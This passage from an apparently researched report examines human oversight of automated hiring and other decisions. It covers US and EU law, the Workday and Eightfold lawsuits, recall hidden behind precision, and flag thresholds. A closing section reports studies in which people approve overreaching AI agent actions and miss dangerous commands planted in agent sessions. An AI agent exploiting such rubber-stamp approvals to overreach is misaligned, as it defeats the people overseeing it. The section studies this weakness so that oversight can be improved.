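Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people before using it, explain on request how it worked in their case, and in many cases let them opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Another exception covers some hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

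In California, real human involvement takes a decision outside these rules, whereas under the AI Act a reviewer doesn't change a system's classification. A closed product makes that involvement hard to prove. The retailer's recruiters have authority over the 500 people they see, but without scores or reasons they may struggle to show that they know how to interpret the ranking. Nobody meets any of the three conditions for the other 9,500.

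The regulations also require a business that makes such technology available to another business for significant decisions to share any facts available to it that the customer needs for its own risk assessment. This helps a deployer more directly than the two EU judgments do, although the assessment covers the technology in general and may give recruiters no information about an individual applicant. Businesses may leave trade secrets out of the explanations they give to individuals.

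Employment regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years. That data includes the system's inputs and outputs, so it plainly covers ranks and scores. But the duty applies to records that an employer creates or receives. A retailer whose vendor never sends it the scores could argue that it received none. A rejected applicant could answer that the vendor created them as the retailer's agent, since the regulations also treat agents that screen applicants for an employer as employers. It is safer for the retailer to obtain the scores and keep them.

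Colorado passed a broad act on high-risk AI in 2024. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, the AI company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the act in court, and a stay halted enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the new law as covering automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

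After an adverse decision, a deployer must give the person a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. People can also request the personal data the system used, correct factual errors, and ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration. The attorney general enforces the law and must adopt rules by the same date, 1 January, to clarify the disclosures.

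A retailer could probably describe the technology's *role* without knowing anyone's score, by saying that software ranked the applications and recruiters saw the first 500. That is less than the explanation of the logic that the EU requires, unless the attorney general's rules demand more. Human review is the harder requirement to meet with a closed product, because someone has to open the rejected application and be able to change the result.

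### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals for about half a century. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so the lender cannot substitute a plausible guess.

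A lender therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that its vendor's product is opaque. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of these rules, stated in a 2022 circular that a lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on a sample form when that reason doesn't reflect the real one.

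The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but not these two circulars. It did withdraw a 2024 circular that, as Built In reports, had treated algorithmic scores used in hiring as subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Circulars only explain the law, so Regulation B would still require specific and accurate reasons even if the Bureau withdrew the other two.

This rule is stricter for the deployer than Article 26 of the AI Act, which contains no general duty to reject a product with missing controls. A bank that buys a score without usable reasons cannot lawfully refuse people based on it, so the bank has to get the reasons from the vendor or buy another product. The rule does not require a person to review the refusal, so a fully automatic lender can comply by sending accurate reasons.

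### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit about a hiring vendor is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023. Workday sells human resources software that many large employers use to receive and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites from 2017 on and got none. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He alleges that the screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

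Federal laws against employment discrimination cover an employer's agents. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that these laws did not cover it as a software vendor. She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because the plaintiff, Mobley, had not adequately alleged that it found workers for employers.

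The judge was deciding whether the complaint could proceed, so she took its allegations as true. She did not rule on whether Workday's software rejected Mobley or discriminated against anyone.

The judge contrasted software "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" with tools that take part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others. She noted that the complaint did not describe Workday's customers as tightly controlling its tools. At the hearing, she asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor deliberately sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers using it don't know. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know. The judge concluded that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional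 discrimination. On this logic, the more a vendor hides from its customers, the harder it is to say that the customers alone made the decision.

Mobley continued with claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025 the court let him notify other applicants over 40, who could then join the age claim. Three more named plaintiffs have since joined the case.

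On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin mostly refused to dismiss the latest version of the complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act can proceed even for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. The judge held that the act makes a vendor directly liable for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable.

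She also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who alleges that such tools can infer poor health from signs like medical leave. The judge struck out a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory based on Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. Workday responded that the claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday also told HR Dive that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that it designs its tools with human oversight "at their core".

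Workday developed that argument in two filings on 10 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) quotes. It opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes of applicants and asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says that for most of those people there is no evidence that its AI ever scored, ranked or screened them.

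Some of this is a good defence if the evidence supports it. An employer that turned a feature off, or whose recruiters read every application, is in a very different position from the retailer with its 500 names. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as at the nearly 500 that had not. This comparison reveals little about what the software did, because the outcomes were rejection or silence, which is how most job applications end with or without AI.

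The applicants also have trouble getting evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated it and legal privilege protected it. Judge Lin is due to hear the November motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated.

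### Kistler v. Eightfold

A second lawsuit challenges secret scoring and doesn't depend on proving bias. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another hiring vendor, on 20 January 2026. They allege that it scores applicants' "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5 without telling them, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). The software also allegedly labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before any human reads their applications, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

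The plaintiffs say that these scores and profiles are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that covers background checks as well as credit files. If they are right, an employer would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute errors with Eightfold. To provide that copy, the employer would need to have the report itself, so a win for the plaintiffs would also give deployers access to scores that their products now hide.

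Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company says it only makes software that employers use internally to analyse information that applicants provide. In its July reply brief, described in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold denies compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports. The dispute probably depends on that last point. A vendor looks more like a background-check company than a software supplier if it adds data from elsewhere and delivers a verdict on each person, rather than just sorting the CVs its customer received. The plaintiffs' account of what Eightfold does is so far only an allegation.

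### Who bears liability

A deployer usually remains liable when it buys the decision from a vendor. A retailer that is a controller and violates people's rights under Article 22 faces GDPR fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €80 million, more than the AI Act's maximum for breaching its oversight duties. People who suffer damage can also claim compensation from the controller. The vendor, as processor, is liable to them only if it broke the GDPR's rules for processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions, so a vendor that did exactly what the contract said may not owe them compensation.

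In the United States, Workday is the only defendant in *Mobley*, but its customers could still be liable. Judge Lin's 2024 order restates the settled rule that employers cannot avoid liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to someone else. Under agency law, the vendor can also be a defendant. The liability provisions in Colorado's new law void contract terms that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

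The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes vendors more liable for certain kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product and holds the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, without requiring proof of fault. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

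Its evidence rules could matter most for closed products, because hiding scores and logs can hurt the vendor's case in court. Suppose a hospital's software ranks emergency patients by urgency but hides how uncertain each ranking is, and a patient deteriorates while waiting. If she sues the vendor and presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The vendor can ask for measures to protect its trade secrets. If it fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

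The Directive won't help the retailer's rejected applicants much. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data, and its preamble says that discrimination or purely economic loss does not by itself create liability. The hospital and the retailer can't use it to claim for their own losses either. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in a wider range of claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

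A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination must rely mainly on employment law, under which missing information can count against the employer. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that an unsuccessful candidate has no general right to learn whom the employer hired or why, but that a refusal to disclose anything may help establish a presumption of discrimination. If that presumption is established, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. A retailer without scores, reasons or access to the rejected applications would have very little evidence to offer.

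## Seeing the outputs

The scores, reasons and rejected applications that the retailer would lack in court are missing from its everyday oversight too.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and co-authors, a group of German researchers in computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, asked when human oversight works. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), they take its main purpose to be reducing risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective only if four conditions hold:

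- Causal power. The reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores.
- Epistemic access. The reviewer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. This doesn't require perfect knowledge.
- Self-control. The reviewer can decide what to do and then do it. Exhaustion undermines this, as does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
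- Fitting intentions. The reviewer wants to reduce the risk. A lazy reviewer fails this condition, and so does a racist one who uses overrides to push down applicants of colour.

A product can directly block a reviewer's causal power and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues link several features of a system's technical design, such as options to intervene and explanations of outputs, only to these two. Self-control and fitting intentions depend more on the reviewer and the workplace, for example on training, motivation and how the employer designs the job.

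Even if the retailer's recruiters are conscientious, well rested and keen to treat everyone fairly, they cannot oversee the rejection of 9,500 people whose applications they never see. All four conditions are necessary, so good intentions cannot make up for missing knowledge. Showing recruiters what the product hides would not guarantee good oversight either. Sterz and colleagues warn of a conflict of roles when the same person must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates to interview.

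On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. A recruiter who neither knows about a wrongful rejection nor has power over it is therefore not morally responsible for it. They caution against applying this to law, where the retailer may well be liable anyway.

### What the display should contain

A reviewer judging a case needs to see the system's output, the input used to produce it, some indication of how reliable the output is, and the reasons for it. The reviewer also needs to know about the cases the system filtered out in order to judge the system itself.

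A real recruitment tool shows how much can go wrong when these are missing. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025), in *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, interviewed two recruiters and a software developer about a tool that searches a recruitment company's database for candidates. Three interviews cannot show how common the problems are, but they describe in some detail how the tool works. It extracts, scores and ranks in the usual way. It combines a score for similarity of meaning with a score from fixed rules, then adjusts the total for how far the candidate lives from the employer.

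The recruiters see the order but not the scores, so they cannot tell whether the first candidate is far ahead of the twentieth or almost level. Brännström and colleagues point out that this may make candidates seem more different than they are. In the retailer's case, applicants 500 and 501 might have scored 71.2 and 71.1. A recruiter who saw those figures would know that the cut-off between them was close to arbitrary.

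If the client had supplied its own job description, the tool discarded the one the recruiter had entered. The recruiters did not know this, so they were judging the results against a description the software had never used. A display of the input should therefore include both the job requirements the system applied and the information it extracted from each CV. A recruiter who could compare the extracted information with the original CV would have a good chance of noticing if the software had misread it.

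A match score of 30 out of 100 indicates a poor match, while a confidence score estimates how reliable that result is. If the software could barely read an applicant's CV, it might give a low match score with low confidence, and a recruiter who saw both scores would know to open the CV.

The distance adjustment shows why reasons matter. It favours candidates who live near employers, which tends to mean those in cities and industrial regions. A recruiter filling a remote job would want to ignore it, but first needs to know that it exists. Brännström and colleagues recommend showing recruiters the separate scores that make up the total. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, says a product should show fixed filters such as location, salary or permission to work explicitly, and not combine them into a single score. The review also warns that reasons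 written by a language model need checking against the source evidence, because they can be plausible but wrong.

### What the European Data Protection Supervisor asks for

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that systems provide confidence scores, to help people judge how reliable an output is, and a clear explanation of how the system reached a decision. It also recommends interfaces that encourage critical thinking without overloading the user.

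In May 2026 the EDPS turned its advice into a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves. Several items concern what a system displays or makes traceable:

- The system displays its outputs with confidence scores.
- Users receive plain-language summaries of the system's logic, or of the reasoning for each decision under review.
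- Users can trace every decision to the grounds for it.
- Override buttons or commands are easy to reach.
- The interface masks sensitive data that the review does not strictly need.

The checklist isn't a test of legal compliance, and it wasn't written for private retailers, but a retailer could still find it useful as a list of questions to ask a vendor's sales team. Its display items leave a large gap for a product like the retailer's, though. The vendor could satisfy most of the list for the decisions "under review" by adding a confidence score and a paragraph of reasoning to each of the 500 names, and the recruiters would still learn nothing more about the other 9,500 applicants. The only item that comes close to addressing this is one on auditing, under which samples of decision logs should include both positive and negative outcomes.

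### Why 70% can hide 47%

Suppose 350 of the 500 applicants on the retailer's list are suitable for the job, and 400 of the 9,500 hidden applicants are too.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Hidden | 400 | 9,100 | 9,500 |
| Total | 750 | 9,250 | 10,000 |

A recruiter who carefully reads all 500 applications the product shows can work out its precision, the share of those applicants who are suitable, which is 70% (350 ÷ 500). Without seeing the hidden applications, the recruiter cannot work out recall, the share of all suitable applicants that the product showed. Here 750 applicants were suitable, so recall is about 47% (350 ÷ 750) and the product hid more than half of them.

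The recruiter cannot work out recall from the 500 applications on the screen, however attentively they read them, because it also depends on how many of the 9,500 hidden applicants are suitable. Recall could be anywhere from below 4%, if all of them are suitable, to 100%, if none are. To narrow that range, someone has to check at least a sample of the hidden applications.

If 30 of the last 50 people shown in a ranked list are suitable, the vendor probably set the cut-off too high and there are more good applicants just below it. But the recruiter cannot tell how many, and the list doesn't help them find someone the software ranked 8,000th because it misread the CV.

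The ranking in this example is quite good. If the retailer had picked 500 applications at random, it would have expected to find about 38 suitable people, not 350. A recruiter who remembers what unsorted applications were like may be impressed by a list in which 70% of the applicants are suitable and see no reason to ask about the rest.

The table also shows that the 400 applicants were missed for two reasons. A list of 500 could never hold all 750 suitable people, so even a perfect ranking would have left out 250. The other 150 lost their places to the 150 unsuitable people who made the list. A longer list would help with the first group and a better ranking with the second, but the retailer cannot know that it needs either.

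*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor many cases together and may retrain or redesign the system. The retailer's recruiters can carry out real-time oversight for 500 people. Addressing low recall requires systemic oversight, which a vendor leaves out if it assigns "human review" only to individual names on a shortlist.

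### Reaching people outside the list

Some recruitment systems let the recruiter look beyond the software's selection. Recruiters at the company that Brännström and colleagues studied can search the candidate database themselves, although the tool hides how it scored the people they find. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that adds a second table of candidates whose ranking is especially uncertain and lets the recruiter choose how many of them to see. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, software recommends 100 candidates for each job, and recruiters can also search the whole database of more than 180,000 CVs.

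In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) examined what happens when recruiters use that freedom, using data from 58,765 jobs that Jobindex recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. (Kaya works for Jobindex.) They divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a ratio below 1 means that women were less likely to be selected. In the 37,070 jobs where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.71 if they had simply contacted the software's top candidates. It was 0.79 among the people they chose from the list and 0.88 among those they then found by searching the database.

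Reviewing the list therefore corrected part of the imbalance, and candidates from outside it were even more balanced. The software may also have helped with the search, because recruiters who skipped the recommendations reached a ratio of only 0.81. However, recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so the two sets of jobs may differ in other ways. The ratio measures gender balance, not how many suitable people the software missed. Even so, a recruiter confined to the 100 recommended names could not have made the most balanced selections in the data.

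### Whether scores and explanations help people catch errors

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested oversight with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

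About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The display was unusually open, with a grade for each characteristic as well as an overall grade, so a participant might see two pluses beside "male" and two minuses beside "female". The researchers also told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

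The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those deciding alone favoured women, but those using the generic AI discriminated against them. Showing people that the system gave women lower marks, and warning them about it, did not stop the marks from influencing their choices.

But participants often went against the AI's grades. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and no display can change that intention. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study,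 concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair, but every participant with an AI also saw its grades for each characteristic, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding those grades would have helped or hurt.

People sometimes defer much more. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with recommendations from a deliberately biased simulated AI. Participants showed little bias without recommendations, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the AI was severely biased, their choices matched its picks about 90% of the time. The two experiments used different tasks, so the gap between 55% and 90% is not evidence that open grades make people more independent.

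Other recent experiments have looked more closely at explanations, with mostly disappointing results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. They also knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, but they made poor use of this information.

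The explanation format that misleads people most can depend on their experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often participants switched to a wrong AI suggestion. Written explanations were the most misleading for participants with no AI experience, with a switch rate of 73.3%, while bar charts were the most misleading for experienced participants, at 59.0%. A vendor would struggle to choose one format that suited every customer's staff.

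Sometimes explanations changed very little. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about fairness in simulated parole decisions. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without them and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Agreement is a crude measure, since a person who agrees less often may be rejecting correct recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation had no effect on people's confidence in their decisions. They were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so information about certainty may affect people even when explanations do not.

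*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks. People and AI together did better than either alone where the AI did not outperform people, which suggests that a reviewer is most useful on cases that the software handles badly. At the retailer, those probably include unusual or badly formatted CVs, many of which the product has hidden.

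### Whether showing more makes people defer more

A vendor could use these experiments to defend a closed product, arguing that if explanations make people overconfident, a plain list of names might be safer. The EDPS partly supports this concern, warning that explanations can increase overreliance. It describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the AI recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, adds that clinicians did about equally well overall with and without the recommendations, and that both groups did worse than the system alone.

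The objection is a good reason not to treat an explanation as proof of oversight, but a weak one for hiding rejected applicants. Recruiters who cannot see the 9,500 rejected applications already defer to the system on all of them, so showing them some could not make them defer more.

The risk to the 500 people on the list is real, but it depends on what the product shows. Most of these experiments tested the AI's explanation of its own answer, and a persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer look right. Source material, by contrast, lets a reviewer check the answer. If the software's reason for a low rank is "no retail experience" and the CV beside it lists four years in a shoe shop, the recruiter can see the mistake. A recruiter shown only the reason would have to trust it, and one shown only a list of names would have nothing to check.

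The order of display matters too. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting reviewers form their own view before they see the output, and the EDPS wants auditors to consider whether that would work better. Barot describes a study of doctors whose diagnoses got worse when they received bad advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Barot suggests this may be partly because they had not made up their minds before seeing the advice. A hiring product could withhold scores and reasons until the recruiter has rated an application.

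That would only partly work for the retailer, because every applicant on the shortlist has already passed the software's screening. A fairer test would mix some rejected applications into the recruiters' queue without labelling them. The recruiters would rate each application first and then see its score, its rank and whether the product had rejected it. The vendor would have to release the rejected applications as well as the scores.

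## Flagging, overriding and stopping

Even if a product shows every output, someone has to find the wrong ones among thousands and correct them in time. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the retailer's software overlooked an applicant's four years in a shoe shop because her CV has an unusual two-column layout. To correct this, the software has to estimate how likely its assessment is to be right and send her application to a review queue if the estimate falls below a threshold. A recruiter then has to read her CV and make a decision that replaces the software's, and every other system that received the rejection has to receive the correction. The retailer's product does none of this, and products that do some of it can still fail at any step.

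### Choosing a threshold

Engineers call the first two steps selective prediction. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains, the system gives each case a confidence score and commits to its answer only if the score reaches a threshold. The other cases can go to an expert. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases, often their error rate. A higher threshold lowers coverage and should lower selective risk.

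Flagging cases by confidence can also send most of them to human review. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes software that classifies defects on industrial surfaces and sends a case to human review if its confidence is below 0.90. In a test on 270 samples, 237 went to review, including both of the system's errors. People would therefore have had to check 237 cases to correct two.

The best threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a formula. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the result is still wrong after review. Accepting the output costs (1 − q)L on average and reviewing it costs c + rL, so review is worthwhile when

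q < 1 − r − c/L

If a review costs €2, a wrongful rejection costs €100, and 10% of results are still wrong after review, the retailer should review every case in which q is below 0.88. If a wrongful rejection costs only €10, the cut-off falls to 0.70. If it costs €100 but half the results are still wrong after review, because recruiters cannot open the CVs, the cut-off is 0.48. A closed product therefore makes review look like poor value by making reviewers less accurate. The cut-off also depends on whose loss the formula counts, since wrongly rejecting a good shop assistant costs the retailer much less than it costs the applicant.

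Deployers need to set alert thresholds themselves because the right threshold can differ between sites, even for the same product. Epic, a supplier of patient-record software, has a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, even though each had a version tuned to its own patients. If they had swapped thresholds, the first would have missed many more cases and the second would have raised many more false alarms.

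Even at these thresholds, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

The model also gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before they had a usable score. A missing score must be displayed differently from a low one. Similarly, in hiring, an unreadable CV should go to the queue rather than the bottom of the ranking.

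Proctorio, a product that monitors online exams, gives its customers more control. Miami University tells instructors that they can change how strictly it rates behaviour even after an exam, and that Proctorio regrades the recordings immediately. The university also warns them that turning on every setting will leave them with hours of flags to sort through, including some for sneezes.

### How much a flag helps

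Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. Its flag marks 100 cases, including 40 of the errors. Assume reviewers recognise and correct every error they see.

| | Cases read | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Random cases | 100 | about 5 | about 45 |

The random cases contain about 5 errors because 5% of all decisions are wrong. Reviewers would have to read about 800 random cases to correct 40 errors, eight times as many as they would have to read if the product showed its flags.

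Reviewers don't catch every error they see. If they recognise only half, they correct 20 errors with the flag and two or three without it. That is still about eight times as many with the flag, but 30 errors remain. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, suggests that vendors can build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment, so that deployers can measure whether their reviewers notice.

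The flag misses 10 errors among the 900 unflagged decisions, and reviewers who read only the flagged queue will never find them. A random sample of 100 unflagged decisions would contain about one of these errors on average. Nearly a third of such samples would contain none, so one clean sample is weak evidence that the flag catches every error.

### Confident errors

A system's confidence is a poor guide to some of its mistakes. Suppose the software drops the column with the shoe-shop applicant's work history. The ranking model then receives what looks like a complete application from someone with no retail experience. It gives her a low score with high confidence because nothing in the data it received suggests a problem.

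*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a design with two thresholds. The system accepts cases with very high scores, rejects those with very low scores, and sends the rest to people. It would automatically reject the shoe-shop applicant.

A stricter threshold might not send her case to a reviewer either. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out that if confidence does not track error, the error rate among automatic decisions may not fall as the threshold rises. Suppose the system is very confident about all 10 errors that the flag missed, and a stricter threshold sends reviewers another 300 cases, all correct. Reviewers now read 400 cases instead of 100 but still find 40 errors, and the error rate among the remaining automatic decisions rises from 1.1% to 1.7%. *12 Myths About Automated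 Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists a similar warning from the EDPS that most systems cannot accurately judge their own limits, so they may not hand over to a person when they should.

In an extreme example from exam monitoring, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues had 30 computer science students take a test and asked six of them to cheat (*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, 2021). Proctorio flagged none of the six. Staff who reviewed the recordings caught one of them and wrongly suspected one honest student. The reviewers found whole recordings so boring that they skipped to the moments the software had highlighted, which made them likely to miss whatever it had missed.

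The researchers then tried to design settings that would expose each known cheat, and failed for three of the six. The experiment was small and old, and its students were unusually good with computers, so its results can't be used to estimate how often the current product fails. But they show that a deployer can achieve only so much by adjusting thresholds, because no setting will flag behaviour that the product doesn't record.

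Flags can also be unfair. *Re-Examining the Examiners* (Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 357 students in which monitoring software flagged Black students and students with darker skin significantly more often. A teacher who watches only the flagged recordings is unlikely to catch light-skinned students who cheat.

A deployer therefore needs some way of choosing cases for review that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as random selection, applicants' requests or simple rules. For example, if the software extracted only 60 words from a two-page CV, a recruiter should look at the CV, however confident the model is.

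### Approval steps in AI agents

A reviewer can receive a case without examining it closely. The clearest recent evidence comes from AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, changing files or sending messages. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identified 15 agent products in use that pause to ask a person for approval, most of them before individual commands or calls to other software.

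Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check stopped 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

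The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. But other studies found similar results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervising a simulated day of agent work approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, depending on how the system chose what to ask. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some of its actions without looking closely.

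Part of the problem is that approval requests display a command but not its effects, so a user who approves a routine-looking script also approves whatever code is inside it (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend making clear whether an action can be undone. A hiring agent should ask, "Email rejections to 9,500 applicants? You cannot recall these emails," rather than "Run step 4?"

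Asking for approval less often may also help. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably happen because users change their minds rather than because they spot a danger, but a plan at least gives them something substantial to judge. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then blocking the most dangerous, allowing low-risk ones automatically and asking a person about the rest.

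The 89% result may not carry over to hiring, so it may not justify replacing the recruiter with an automated check. A wrongful rejection looks just like thousands of correct ones, whereas a command that deletes a database looks dangerous. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Getting a correction through

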